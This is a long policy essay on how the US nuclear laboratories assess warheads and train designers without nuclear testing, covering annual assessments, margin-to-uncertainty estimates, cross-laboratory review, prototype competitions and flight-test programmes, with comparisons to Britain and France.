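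An assessment begins with surveillance. Suppose technicians at Pantex take apart a warhead and find that one part has shrunk slightly. The laboratory opens an investigation, and engineers check whether the same part has shrunk in other warheads. Designers then put the new measurement into a simulation code and calculate whether the weapon would still work.

If the answer depends on something the designers don't understand well, they can ask for an experiment. In a hydrodynamic test, explosives compress a mock-up made with another metal in place of plutonium while X-ray machines photograph it. A subcritical experiment in Nevada uses real plutonium. Designers also compare the code with archived results from old nuclear tests. A code that accounts for the shrunken part but no longer reproduces those results is probably flawed.

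Each year, Sandia and whichever design laboratory is responsible for the warhead put all this into a technical report. It covers safety, reliability, yield, open investigations and planned changes. Staff from the other laboratories criticise the draft. In the process the panel described, three sets of people then reviewed the reports:

- The laboratory directors each wrote a letter to the secretaries of defence and energy, giving their own view of the stockpile.
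- The head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations, wrote another letter after taking advice from a team of independent experts.
- The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint committee of the two departments, prepared the final report.

The two secretaries then told the President whether the country needed to test. As of 1999, they had always told him it did not. The directors have continued to take part in this process, and Webster (2012), a talk by the head of weapons physics at Los Alamos, lists their yearly assessment among the requirements of stewardship.

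The panel found that all three reviews relied on the same detailed technical work, and that nobody above the military officers assigned to each weapon examined that work closely. If the laboratory overlooked the shrunken part's effect on a neighbouring part, every later reviewer would probably overlook it too.

The reliability figures in these reports could also mislead. Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2001) write in *FY 2000 Report to Congress* that the laboratories had always rated the nuclear components as 100 percent reliable. A weapon's official reliability was therefore just the reliability of its other parts. If those parts worked 97 percent of the time, the official figure would be 97 percent. But if the nuclear components also had a 5 percent chance of failing independently, the true figure would be about 92 percent. The laboratories had no good statistical way to estimate the chance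 of such a failure, because they had tested each design only a few times.

The panel also feared that the process could turn into a "looking-good" exercise in which people avoided hard questions. Even the secrecy rules encouraged good news. Officials could send their documents at a low level of classification when they concluded that no test was needed, but a report of serious trouble would have required a higher one. Anyone who noticed the change would have known that something was wrong. Congress soon fixed this by requiring the secretaries to classify their memorandum every year.

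### Margin and uncertainty

Whether the country needs to test is a yes-or-no question, and the answer doesn't show how close a weapon is to failing. The laboratories therefore developed more formal ways to estimate each weapon's room for error. *FY 2003 Report to Congress* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 2003) describes considerable progress in this work by 2003.

The public version of this measure expresses confidence as a margin, M, divided by an uncertainty, U. The margin is how far a weapon exceeds some threshold it must reach to work. The uncertainty is how far off the estimate of that margin might be.

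Suppose a quantity inside a weapon must reach at least 50 units, and designers expect it to reach 60. The margin is 10. If they think their estimate could be wrong by 4, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 10 / 4 = 2.5. At worst, the quantity would reach 56 and the weapon would still work. If reviewers put the uncertainty at 8, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the worst case is 52. At an uncertainty of 12, the ratio is below 1 and the weapon might fail.

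The designers and reviewers in this example expect the same performance from the weapon and disagree only about how far to trust the calculation. Designers used to learn that kind of judgement from tests.

The uncertainty may look like a measurement, but people have to build it up from several sources. Suppose the designers identify two, one of 3.2 units and one of 2.4. If the two errors are independent, the usual way to combine them is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

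U = √(3.2² + 2.4²) = √16 = 4

If the two errors have a common cause, they might always occur together. The designers should then simply add them, which gives an uncertainty of 5.6 and a ratio of about 1.8. Somebody has to decide whether to assume this.

A reviewer might also remember an old test that gave an odd result, and argue that the designers have left out a third source of error, of about 6.9 units. Adding it as another independent error raises the uncertainty to 8, which halves the ratio from 2.5 to 1.25. A reviewer who didn't remember the test might have accepted 2.5.

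The method is still useful, because people using it must say exactly what they disagree about. It also helps managers choose experiments. In this example, an experiment that halved the third source of error would raise the ratio from 1.25 to about 1.9, while one that halved the smallest would raise it only to about 1.3.

But the ratio covers only the thresholds that somebody has thought to include. A weapon could have a ratio of 2.5 for every item on the list and still fail because of something else. In their 2003 report, Agnew and colleagues argued that the stockpile must contain such "unknown unknowns". They pointed out that Delta and Titan rockets had a series of launch failures in the mid-1990s after decades of use, and that the laboratories had found serious problems in the stockpile every few years. Fogbank's impurity is an example from manufacturing, since nobody could have estimated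 a margin for an ingredient they didn't know mattered.

A laboratory can also improve the ratio by increasing the margin. The panel worried that some existing warheads had very thin margins because their designers had worked so hard to save weight and material. It described these designs as "fussy" and said tests had produced inconsistencies that nobody understood. Larger margins would make judgement less critical, but they usually require changes to the weapon or a new design.

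### Checking by the other laboratory

Los Alamos and Livermore can both design the nuclear part of a warhead, so each can check the other's work. In 1999, Agnew and colleagues called such reviews a "surrogate" for the challenge to assumptions and the risk of failure that came with nuclear tests.

The value of a second laboratory's review depends on how differently the two laboratories think. Suppose each would miss a certain kind of flaw 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss it only 4 percent of the time. If they used the same data and made the same assumptions, both might miss it 20 percent of the time, and the second review would add nothing. The real figure is presumably in between. Two laboratories with different codes and different experience should do better than two teams at the same laboratory.

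The most thorough review of this kind was the Dual Revalidation of the W76. Experts from all the weapons laboratories went back over its design, test and manufacturing data with modern methods. The panel was impressed by how much the experts learned, but the review took about three and a half years and a lot of work from experienced designers. At that rate, covering the whole stockpile would have taken more than thirty years, by which time most of those designers would have died or retired.

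The Department of Energy preferred a cheaper exercise called baselining, in which one laboratory would review its own data and codes. The panel objected because baselining left out the rival laboratory. It accepted that Dual Revalidation had been too slow but wanted the department to speed it up instead of replacing it.

The panel also suggested ways to make criticism part of somebody's job. One was a "Devil's Advocate" review, in which an independent team would list every way a weapon could fail in the next ten years, whether or not its members believed the weapon would fail. A young physicist may be reluctant to tell a famous designer that his warhead doesn't work, but will find it easier if she has been told to look for faults.

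In its third report, the Foster Panel (formally the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile, 2002) explained how this might work for the B61 bomb. Los Alamos would set up a "red team" of its own staff, and possibly retired designers, to look for weaknesses. Livermore would review the work separately. The designers would have to answer both sets of criticism before the directors made their decisions.

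The panel thought the annual process was adequate in the short run but not in the long run. It had worked because the warheads had been through nuclear tests and experienced people were judging them, but both advantages would weaken over time. A year later the panel reported that the laboratories had strengthened their independent reviews, but it still wanted the director of the other laboratory to give a formal second opinion on every warhead.

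The National Academies found that by 2015 Livermore and Los Alamos had written guidance for major reviews, such as those for the annual assessment and life extension programmes, but still not for most other peer reviews. Staff therefore had no general rules about when these other reviews were necessary, who should take part or what to do with the findings. Sandia had useful written guidance. The Foster Panel had worried more about Sandia, because no other laboratory designs the same non-nuclear parts and can check them. Perhaps Sandia wrote better guidance because it couldn't rely on another laboratory to find its mistakes.

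Informal review depends on experienced people knowing when to ask for help and whom to ask. Newcomers don't know this, so written guidance can help them, even though it can't make a reviewer perceptive.

Tabirian (2016) reports in *Committee* that the same study concluded that design competition was not adequate to maintain design and production skills. This could also weaken review, because someone who has never had to choose between two ways of making a weapon may find it hard to criticise another person's choice.

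Outside experts have sometimes been willing to rely on this kind of review for a new weapon. In 2007 a panel led by Bruce Tarter, another former director of Livermore, concluded that the country could make and certify a proposed new warhead without a nuclear test. But the panel said the laboratories would need more intensive technical reviews, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. nuclear arms policy for future is ill-defined, panel says*.

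### The National Ignition Facility as practice in prediction

Reviewers can argue about a calculation for years, but an experiment settles at least some of the argument if people write down their predictions before they see the result. The best-known recent example comes from the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which uses 192 laser beams to compress and heat a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. The goal is ignition, in which fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered to the target.

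The facility was partly meant to give weapons scientists difficult work after testing ended. In 2001 Agnew and colleagues said ignition was very important for stewardship because it would let the laboratories study questions they otherwise couldn't. But they warned that ignition was "not assured" even if the lasers reached full power.

Livermore completed the National Ignition Facility in 2009 and hoped to achieve ignition by the autumn of 2012. Its simulations suggested this was possible, but the fuel released far less energy than predicted and the campaign ended without ignition. The physicists spent another decade changing the capsules and laser pulses and finding out where their codes were wrong. They achieved ignition in December 2022, when about 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. Before that shot, a Livermore team had forecast a better than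 even chance of ignition, using a statistical model that combined simulations with results from earlier shots.

The failure in 2012 is better evidence about simulation than the success ten years later. Livermore had some of the world's best computers and still employed designers with nuclear test experience. Yet its codes were badly wrong about a new kind of experiment, and the size of the error became clear only when the experiment was run. This should especially worry weapons designers who have to certify something outside the range of old tests.

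The later forecast was good, but a single success is weak evidence of the forecasters' skill. Someone tossing a coin would have had a 50 percent chance of getting it right. A long series of forecasts would be much stronger evidence. If a team said that each of 40 experiments had a 70 percent chance of working, about 28 should work. If only 15 did, the team and everyone relying on its advice would learn that it was overconfident.

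The same method would work for hydrodynamic and subcritical experiments, although the results would probably be secret. A laboratory could ask each designer for a prediction and a range of uncertainty, then count how often the result fell within the range. This would test the estimates of U directly. It would also show whether designers who had taken part in nuclear tests were better at judging uncertainty than those who had not.

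Skill at predicting fusion experiments might not fully carry over to weapons, because the capsule is tiny and the conditions are different. But a generation of physicists has learned from this work how it feels to make a confident public prediction and be wrong.

### Designers who never saw a test

In 1999 the Foster Panel estimated that about 150 American designers with test experience were still alive, most of them retired, and expected about 50 to be alive in 2020. These figures include retirees, so they can't be compared with estimates of how many designers were working.

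The panel wanted to organise these people into a group that would meet current staff regularly, keep up with new research and review proposed changes to weapons. It also thought the laboratories had to finish their new experimental tools while designers with test experience were still there to help. Someone who remembers a test with a surprising result can tell a newcomer whether a new code explains that result or merely hides it.

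There is some evidence that the laboratories still relied a good deal on test experience in the early years after testing ended. By 1999 they had changed the design of some stockpiled weapons without testing the changes, which the panel said they would have done if there had been no moratorium. Experts reviewed the risks and judged them acceptable, but many of those experts had learned the work through nuclear tests in Nevada. Their decisions therefore can't show how well a group with no test experience would judge such risks.

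Newcomers have some advantages. They have better computers and X-ray images, and they have learned more from surveillance about how weapons age than their predecessors needed to know. They may also be more willing to question a design they didn't help create.

The old test data are of limited use for checking newcomers. Designers have adjusted the codes to fit these results for decades, so a code that reproduces them hasn't predicted anything. The panel said that existing codes contained tens of thousands of equations and numbers, some based on dependable experiments and some on rough guesses. It worried most that designers might one day get an acceptable answer from a code and not know whether to believe it.

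The case for trusting newcomers' judgment therefore depends on the weapon. If a warhead has changed little since it was tested, they can compare it with a design known to have worked, and the case is strong, especially if the other laboratory agrees. The case is weaker for a new or heavily modified weapon, because they have to judge how far the old test results still apply.

### Better understanding or weaker skills?

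Supporters of stewardship often say that it has taught the laboratories more than testing did. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reports wide agreement at a workshop in about 2011 that the laboratories knew "significantly more" about American weapons than they had during the testing era. Participants included officials from NNSA and the Defense Department, scientists who advise the government and people from non-governmental organisations. The officials had an interest in saying that their programme worked, but some of the others had less reason to defend it.

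Scheber (2025) argues in *Responsive Infrastructure* that the laboratories depend too much on simulation, do too few experiments and use only some of their skills in each life extension programme. A decade earlier, an experienced designer had told him and a co-author that "the codes always lie". In Scheber's view, new designers can't learn where the simulation codes are unreliable without enough experiments to compare them with.

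His best evidence is the number of experiments. The same study quoted a designer who thought the laboratories should do about twelve hydrodynamic tests a year. They did four in fiscal year 2013 and seven in 2014. Scheber says they did four hydrodynamic tests in 2023 and only one subcritical experiment in 2024.

These figures support him less than he suggests. The 2023 figure covers only one Los Alamos facility, so it may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Twelve a year was one designer's opinion. Counting experiments also doesn't measure how much people learn from each one, and modern instruments can record far more than old ones. Still, even twelve experiments would not give many designers a chance to lead one each year, and with four or seven, most newcomers would have to learn from experiments led by others.

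Scheber accepts that the laboratories themselves have generally been a success. They have attracted good scientists, improved surveillance and completed or begun life extension programmes for almost every warhead. But he quotes a former laboratory director's warning that the completed programmes were "modest" in complexity, took a very long time and often ran into serious difficulties. They are therefore only weak evidence of how well the laboratories would handle more complex changes.

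The two sides are partly talking about different things. The laboratories as a whole can understand plutonium or ageing explosives better than they did in 1990, while a typical designer has less practice at making risky decisions and finding out whether they were right. Both claims are probably true. The two sides still disagree about whether better understanding can make up for less practice. The annual assessments can't settle this, because the people who write them are the ones whose judgement is in question.

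### What another test would teach

The current debate about resuming tests is mostly about other countries, but it also raises the question of whether a test would restore expertise. The energy secretary considers explosive testing unnecessary, which implies that he trusts the laboratories' current methods.

A single test could be valuable if it exposed a mistake that everyone shared, as one did after the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. A successful test would be less informative, because one more success would barely change the statistics. The Foster Panel pointed out that there were only a few test results for each type of nuclear weapon, less than a tenth as many as for conventional weapons.

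One test would also do little to train designers, who used to learn from one test after another. To train them that way again, the United States would need to test regularly for many years. No official has publicly proposed doing this to train designers.

Weapon designers would probably learn least from the quickest test. Current policy allows 36 months to prepare a simple test, which could show that a weapon exploded but not much about why. Scheber wants the country to be able to carry out a fully instrumented test within two years. Such a test would be more useful to designers, but few people with experience building the instruments remain.

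In 2002 the Foster Panel called for a readiness time of three months to a year, depending on the type of test. It found that many people at the laboratories and NNSA didn't want to spend money on this, because they thought testing would never resume and that their other programmes would suffer. The concern about other programmes is reasonable if the aim is to keep designers in practice, because the money needed to prepare for one nuclear test might pay for several smaller experiments, and a young designer could make a prediction before each one.

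## Practice through new designs and prototypes

Predicting the results of experiments teaches young designers to judge a calculation, but not to design a warhead. Refurbishing an old warhead doesn't teach them much about design either. According to the National Academies, the refurbishments of the W76 warhead and the B61 bomb largely rebuilt the original nuclear part, with new materials where necessary. Designers on such projects have to judge whether a new material will change the weapon's performance, but they never have to decide how large the weapon should be, or which of two useful features to give up when there isn't room for both.

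Sandia's engineers get more design practice because they have to design replacements for electronic parts that go out of production. But the replacements have to fit the old nuclear part, so they can't design from scratch either.

The National Academies concluded in 2015 that the laboratories needed "full" design competitions, in which teams think of a new way to meet a threat, design the whole weapon and build an engineering prototype to learn whether the idea is practical, but don't conduct a nuclear test. The laboratories held design competitions routinely during the Cold War, although they couldn't afford to build a prototype every time. Between 1992 and 2015 they held no full competition for the nuclear part of a weapon.

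### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The Reliable Replacement Warhead study, which began in May 2005, was the nearest thing to a new design project. Los Alamos and Sandia's New Mexico staff formed one team, and Livermore and Sandia's California staff formed the other. They had 18 months to design a replacement for the W76. The government wanted a warhead that was very reliable, safer and more secure than the old one, and fairly easy to make from available materials. The teams also had to avoid some hazardous materials, and the laboratories had to be able to certify the design without a nuclear test.

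These aims conflict, so designers and engineers had to compromise. Suppose a physicist wants a part to be accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre because that makes its behaviour easier to predict. The engineer replies that the factory would have to reject half the parts to meet that tolerance. The physicist can accept a less accurate part if the design has more margin, but the extra margin might make the weapon heavier, and the missile can carry only a limited weight. A refurbishment team rarely has to make such compromises, because the original designers made them forty years ago.

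The teams submitted preliminary designs in March 2006, and the laboratories reviewed them in May, according to a post on Military.com, *dazed and confused by rrw part 4* (2006). Both teams then revised their work in response to the reviews and Defense Department comments. The National Academies found that the study had motivated the staff and that both teams had produced innovative designs.

The way NNSA ran the competition did lasting damage, though. Each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting attended by NNSA and Defense Department officials, before the two teams had dealt with the criticisms privately as scientists. This gave engineers who noticed a flaw in the rival design a reason to save it for the meeting instead of telephoning the other team, as they normally would. The reviews improved both designs, but the laboratories resented the process and still mistrusted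 NNSA in 2015.

By contrast, the two laboratories have worked well together since 2008 on independent reviews for each other's annual assessments. The results go only to the director who asked for the review. Current and former directors told the National Academies that this works because nobody wins or loses. A design competition always has a loser, but NNSA could have written down the selection criteria beforehand and let the scientists answer criticism before officials heard it. The National Academies recommended both changes and expected them to cost nothing.

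NNSA chose Livermore's design for the Reliable Replacement Warhead in 2007. Congress gave the programme no money for fiscal 2008 because it wanted the government to explain its nuclear strategy first, and it refused funding again the following year. Opponents also argued that a new American warhead would undermine efforts to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution* said that a review by JASON contained many hints of unsolved technical problems. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, still wanted the warhead in late 2008, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The Myth of Nuclear Modernization and the Ikea Bomb* objected that it was no more reliable than existing warheads and would not replace them.

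The two teams had practised making compromises, but because of the cancellation they never built prototypes or learned whether the compromises were good. The National Academies said that designers have to "close the loop", which means at least finding out whether a factory can make what they have designed.

Designers learned even less about this from two later studies, neither of which went beyond computer simulations. One, for a cruise missile warhead, ended with a decision to refurbish the W80 instead. The other considered warheads that both the Navy and the Air Force could use, and the government paused that plan in 2013. Senior staff at both design laboratories told the National Academies that paper studies alone were not enough to maintain designers' skills.

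### A prototype that nobody would field

The National Academies proposed that the laboratories hold a competition about once every five years and build a prototype that would never enter the stockpile. In 2005, an advisory board to the energy secretary had already suggested starting a new version of the Reliable Replacement Warhead every five years, although those warheads were meant for the stockpile.

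Under the later proposal, a few dozen laboratory staff, along with people from the factories and one of the armed services, would design and build a complete nuclear device, including Sandia's parts, and test it in every way short of a nuclear explosion. They would consider what the device would go through on its way to a target but would not expect to fly it. Experienced designers would have to agree that the laboratories could certify it without a nuclear test, so it would have to resemble something that had already worked.

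The committee thought the extra cost would be modest because staff would be using skills that NNSA's science and engineering programmes, which had about $548 million between them in fiscal 2015, should exercise anyway. That estimate seems optimistic. The committee also said the competitions must not delay any refurbishment, but the best people to lead a prototype project are usually the ones most needed on the refurbishments, so prototype work would leave them less time for weapons such as the W76.

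### The Stockpile Responsiveness Program

Congress created a broader form of practice in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2016. The Stockpile Responsiveness Program has to "continually exercise" every capability the country needs to design, certify, produce and deploy nuclear weapons. NNSA set it up in 2016, though its manager at Los Alamos dates the start of the work to 2018. The current law, U.S. Code's *Stockpile responsiveness program*, gives it six objectives:

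1. Maintain and exercise the skills, tools and facilities for every phase of a weapon's life, in both NNSA and the Defense Department.
2. Pass on knowledge, skills and direct experience to the next generation of designers and engineers.
3. Continually demonstrate that the weapons complex can respond, for example with prototypes, flight tests and plans for certifying weapons without nuclear tests.
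4. Develop technologies that could make future refurbishments or new weapons quicker and cheaper.
5. Practise coordination between NNSA and the Defense Department.
6. Keep the ability to build prototypes of other countries' weapons if intelligence agencies need them, and to test these without any nuclear yield.

Only the second objective is directly about training people. The others could help to train them, but a laboratory could meet the fourth with a small team of its best engineers and no newcomers. The third has become more demanding. In June 2025 the law still required the programme to demonstrate its abilities "periodically", but the version Congress adopted that December requires it to do so "continually".

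The best-known projects are flight tests at Los Alamos. Staff design and build a payload of new components and put it in a nose cone, which a private company launches on a rocket over New Mexico. The rocket releases the payload near the top of its flight, and instruments send back data as the payload falls. Staff then recover it from the desert and examine it. Gibson (2024) reports in *Flying high over the Land of Enchantment* that about 100 people from 10 to 15 of the laboratory's divisions take part.

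Each flight costs $5 million to $10 million, compared with $50 million to $100 million for a typical test over the Pacific. The low cost helps with training because the programme can afford failures. Its manager, Stephen Judd, told Gibson that he was looking forward to future ones. A manager with one $50 million flight will want an experienced engineer in charge of every part. If the same money pays for at least five flights, the manager can let a newcomer lead on some of them.

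Building hardware also teaches people things they wouldn't have thought to ask. The Kansas City plant's New Mexico branch took a year and a half to make the first titanium nose cone, and along the way the team discovered that titanium can't be welded in open air. Titanium welders have known this for decades, and the weapons staff could have looked it up, but they would have had no reason to if they had only had to draw the cone.

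The flight of 13 June 2025 was more ambitious than the earlier ones because its rocket, nose cone, heat protection and data transmission system were all new. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Launch helps ensure the readiness of nation's nuclear weapons stockpile* (2025) reported that the project took three years. The team got its data and, according to Gibson's *Fine-tuning flight testing*, recovered the payload.

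Changing so much at once gives staff more to design, but it makes a failure harder to explain, as Y-12 found with Fogbank. Los Alamos reduces this problem by collecting the same flight data in several ways, so that the team can still work out what happened if one transmitter breaks.

The HOT SHOT programme provides similar practice. In fiscal 2019, Sandia National Laboratories launched four HOT SHOT rockets from Hawaii with more than 35 experiments from across the weapons complex on board.

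| Flights | What flew | What the laboratory or agency reported |
|---|---|---|
| HOT SHOT, fiscal 2019 | Four payloads with more than 35 experiments | All launched successfully |
| Stockpile Responsiveness Program, 2021 to mid-2024 | Three payloads on commercial rockets | Cost about a tenth of a Pacific flight |
| Stockpile Responsiveness Program, June 2025 | A full-size payload without nuclear material | Completed in three years; data returned |
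| Aires Tide, May 2026 | A test vehicle designed with the help of AI, dropped twice | Faster and cheaper than usual methods |

### What the exercises have done for skills

These results concern rockets, money and time, and no laboratory appears to have published a measure of what the staff learned. Rayni Jules, an engineer who had graduated four years earlier, told Gibson that he was learning as he went and that the method worked. He may well be right, but he could not know how much he would have learned on a refurbishment instead.

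An exercise can cover the whole design cycle without giving any one person experience of all of it. On a project with 100 people, one engineer might spend three years on an antenna and another might join for the last six months. Perhaps only five or ten would follow the payload from the first sketch to the test in the desert. NNSA could easily count how many people do.

The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* requires NNSA to report the programme's activities, plans and budgets to Congress every two years. The Nuclear Weapons Council must then assess whether the agency's plans support the programme well enough to meet its objectives. The plans could pass this review even if the programme trains very few people.

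Scheber (2025), an outside critic, says in *A Responsive Nuclear Warhead Infrastructure* that NNSA's annual plans acknowledge the instruction from Congress but list no specific actions to carry it out. Los Alamos had publicly described several flights by then, so some work was under way despite the lack of detail in the plans. His more serious complaint is that nobody has practised the complete cycle for decades, from a new or different design through development to at least a prototype. The flights don't refute this, because their payloads had no nuclear part. They have mainly given practice to engineers, while the National Academies were most worried about the physicists.

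### Real warheads as practice

New warheads now offer much more work than the exercises. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* that NNSA requested $913 million for the W87-1 and $1.1 billion for the W93 for fiscal 2027. Together, these requests are about four times the amount it sought for its entire new programme for rapid design and prototypes.

The W87-1 and W93 warheads give people different kinds of practice. Juliana Hsu, who manages the W87-1 at Livermore, says every part of it will be new, whereas earlier refurbishments reused components that the country could no longer make. Pincus, in *As America’s Nuclear Arsenal Upgrades, Usual Testing is Scrapped*, also quotes her as saying that the laboratory is using "well-established design knowledge". People working on the W87-1 therefore probably learn more about manufacturing than about inventing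 a design. Los Alamos is still designing the W93, so newcomers there can take part in decisions made earlier in the design process. The laboratory has already scheduled 11 flight tests for the W93.

Real programmes have advantages as training because everyone takes them seriously, the factories are involved, and someone will eventually have to certify the result. But they are infrequent, and their managers can't treat failure as a useful lesson. A newcomer with a risky idea for the W93 will probably be told to save it for the next warhead. If that is fifteen years away, she may be managing a department by then instead of designing weapons.

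NNSA wants new weapons to arrive faster than that. In 2025 it set up the Nuclear Deterrence Rapid Capabilities Team, which draws staff from across the weapons complex. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities for Nuclear Deterrence* gives the main aim as fielding new weapons in three to five years instead of ten. At that pace, a designer with a 35-year career could work on seven or more complete weapons, one after another, instead of three, and would see the results of design decisions while still remembering making them.

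But a short schedule leaves less time for teaching. A senior designer with three years to deliver a weapon has a strong incentive to do the difficult parts herself. Meeting the target also depends on the factories. Los Alamos had trouble delivering even the first pit for the W87-1 on time, and a quick design doesn't help much if the team has to wait for plutonium parts.

After Congress told it to create a rapid capabilities programme, NNSA proposed for fiscal 2027 to combine work from two older programmes into one called "rapid and advanced capabilities". The new programme would receive $499 million, compared with $305 million for the offices it would absorb. Both figures cover more than the Stockpile Responsiveness Program. The reorganisation was still a request to Congress in May 2026. NNSA also asked for $100 million for a "futures program", which Liang thinks covers three new weapons,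 including one that is probably a bomb for attacking deep bunkers.

Some of the hoped-for speed comes from AI. In June 2026 NNSA presented Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its laboratories and the Kansas City plant had developed using AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. An aircraft had dropped it twice from 32,000 feet in Utah the month before. NNSA said the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than with conventional manufacturing, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* (2026). The figures are hard to interpret without knowing what NNSA compared the vehicle with. The drops were also much gentler than a fall from the edge of space would be.

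If the claim about speed is even half right, staff could design, build and fly something several times in the time one project used to take. How much they learned would depend on which part of the work the AI did. An engineer who tries six shapes and finds out why five are bad learns something about shapes, but if software tries 6,000 and gives her the best one, she has a better vehicle and may not know what was wrong with the others. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, said that human judgement remained "firmly at the center" of the method. His claim would be more credible if the engineers had to predict each result before the vehicle flew.

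### Does practice justify new weapons?

The main objection to using new designs and prototypes for practice is political. If designers need new weapons to stay in practice, the laboratories will always have a reason to ask for them, even if the armed forces don't need them. Other countries may also take American prototypes as a sign that the United States is preparing to build more weapons, and respond by building more themselves.

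The National Academies expected this objection and gave two answers. The first was that Congress had already authorised prototypes, in the defence acts for 2013 and 2015, to help intelligence agencies understand foreign weapons. That shows the proposal was legally unremarkable, but it wouldn't reassure the Chinese government. The second answer, that these prototypes would never enter the stockpile, is better because it separates people who want trained designers from people who want a particular weapon. But other governments can't easily check that promise, and a later president could break it.

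Supporters of new production reply that designers' skill alone won't deter a rival that knows the factories can't make new warheads. Scheber quotes a 2008 paper in which Gates and the energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, wrote that the United States was the only nuclear power in the Non-Proliferation Treaty that could not produce a new warhead. Scheber says this was still true in 2025.

This is a reasonable argument for repairing the factories, but it also supports part of the critics' case. The faster the United States can turn designs into weapons, the more a rival has to plan for weapons that don't exist yet. The fear that deters a rival may also lead it to build more weapons. Neither critics nor supporters have much evidence about which effect is stronger, and it could differ between Russia and China.

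Recent changes have strengthened the critics' argument. The National Academies wanted to keep practice separate from production, but the new programme would both develop prototypes and speed up the delivery of real weapons. The law now requires the Stockpile Responsiveness Program to develop technology for new weapons as well as to train people. An outsider can no longer tell whether a particular rocket launch over New Mexico is an exercise or an early step in developing a weapon, and the staff may not know either.

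The W93 and W87-1 have made it harder to justify designing another weapon as training. Designers had no new warheads to work on in 2015, but now they have two, and the laboratories may struggle to find enough experienced people to supervise the work.

### What a prototype can't teach

Designers can learn much of what they used to learn from nuclear tests by building prototypes that never explode. They have to defend an idea before sceptical colleagues, cope with parts that differ from the drawings, and fail in front of people whose opinion matters. They might not have many fewer projects than designers did in the testing era. With a competition every five years, a designer could take part in two during her first ten years, while her predecessors may have had only a handful of their own tests in the same time.

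But they also learned from their colleagues' tests, which were far more numerous. Two teams that each built one prototype every five years would give newcomers far less to learn from. The cheap flight tests give them more, because there are several a year.

The largest gap in this practice is that designers can't test the nuclear explosion itself. Suppose two teams build prototypes that pass every test the law allows, one compact and unusual, the other bulky and similar to a warhead tested in 1985. The reviewers choose the bulky one because they have more confidence in it. The losing team learns what the reviewers believe, but nobody finds out whether the compact design would have worked. After a few such rounds, young designers may become skilled at meeting reviewers' expectations without learning whether their own judgments about the explosion are correct.

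Requiring experts to agree that a prototype could be certified makes this more likely, because it excludes designs they disagree about. The requirement is still sensible, since a laboratory would learn little from building something it could neither test nor trust. Even the Reliable Replacement Warhead stayed close to old results. Its nuclear components had been tested before 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

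A National Academies committee looked at problems that reviewers had found since testing ended and thought nuclear tests would have revealed few, if any, of them. In one case, a reviewer from Britain's weapons laboratory found a mathematical error in the safety system of a weapon's firing equipment that Sandia's own reviews had missed. The committee also suspected that reviews help mainly by prompting designers to repeat their calculations beforehand and notice their own mistakes. A prototype competition would give designers a strong reason to do the same.

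A design competition would work best while people who have seen real tests can still judge the results. In 2015 the National Academies expected that in about a decade the laboratories would have no staff left with hands-on experience of nuclear weapons design and testing. That was probably a little too pessimistic, but if a competition began in 2027 and took five years, even someone who was 28 at the last test would be 68 by the end.

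## How Britain and France kept design teams after their last tests

Unlike the United States, Britain and France each have only one warhead design organisation, and they have far fewer designers. Britain's is the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) at Aldermaston, west of London. France's is the military applications division of the atomic energy commission (CEA/DAM). In 2018 the division's director, François Geleznikoff, told members of parliament that he could count on two hands the people who understood a whole weapon (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 26*, 2018). He said each took five to ten years to train, which is close to the American estimates.

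Suppose there are ten such people, and each has a 5 percent chance of leaving in any year. On average one leaves every two years, which a good manager can plan for. But each year there is also about a 9 percent chance that two or more will leave. The risk is probably higher in practice, because people who joined together tend to retire together.

### Aldermaston after 1991

AWE still had to finish the warhead for Trident, the American missile that British submarines carry, when the American moratorium closed the Nevada site. The warhead entered service in 1994, and no new one followed it. The government cancelled a planned nuclear missile for aircraft in 1993 and retired its last nuclear bombs in 1998. Private contractors took over running Aldermaston in 1993, and the workforce shrank. Like the Americans, British designers lost nuclear testing and new warhead work at almost the same time.

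The government began to reverse the decline in 2005, when it promised AWE an average of an extra £350 million a year for three years. A longer rebuilding programme was due to run from April 2008 to April 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Delays, deferment and continuous at-sea deterrence*. The defence ministry stopped listing the programme among its major projects in 2022, which may mean it had become smaller.

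The National Audit Office's *Management of nuclear licensed infrastructure projects* found that three nuclear building projects would together cost £1.35 billion more than planned and finish 1.7 to 6.3 years late. The largest was Mensa, a £1.8 billion building at AWE's Burghfield site for assembling and dismantling warheads. The other two were for submarines, so AWE was responsible for only part of the overrun. A late building also delays training, because staff can't practise a new process in it until it is ready.

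Part of the skills shortage was outside AWE's own trades. Prospect, the union for specialist staff, said in its response *NAO report on nuclear-regulated sites highlights need for investment in skills* (2020) that some vital construction projects had trouble finding the right skills, though it thought the situation had improved a good deal since 2016. A country can have enough warhead designers but too few people who know how to build to nuclear safety standards, or the reverse.

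Recent official figures are even broader. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* (2025) predicts that the country's nuclear forces and their suppliers will need more than 65,000 people by 2030. This total includes submarine crews, apprentices at Rolls-Royce and steelworkers in Sheffield, so it gives almost no information about AWE's designers.

French officials have criticised Britain's record more bluntly than British officials have. Geleznikoff told the 2018 hearing that steady effort was a major reason for the quality of France's nuclear forces, and that his British colleagues' "ups and downs" had been harmful. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2023), his successor, Vincenzo Salvetti, said Britain had failed to maintain its submarine skills, had great difficulty building its latest attack submarines, and needed American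 help.

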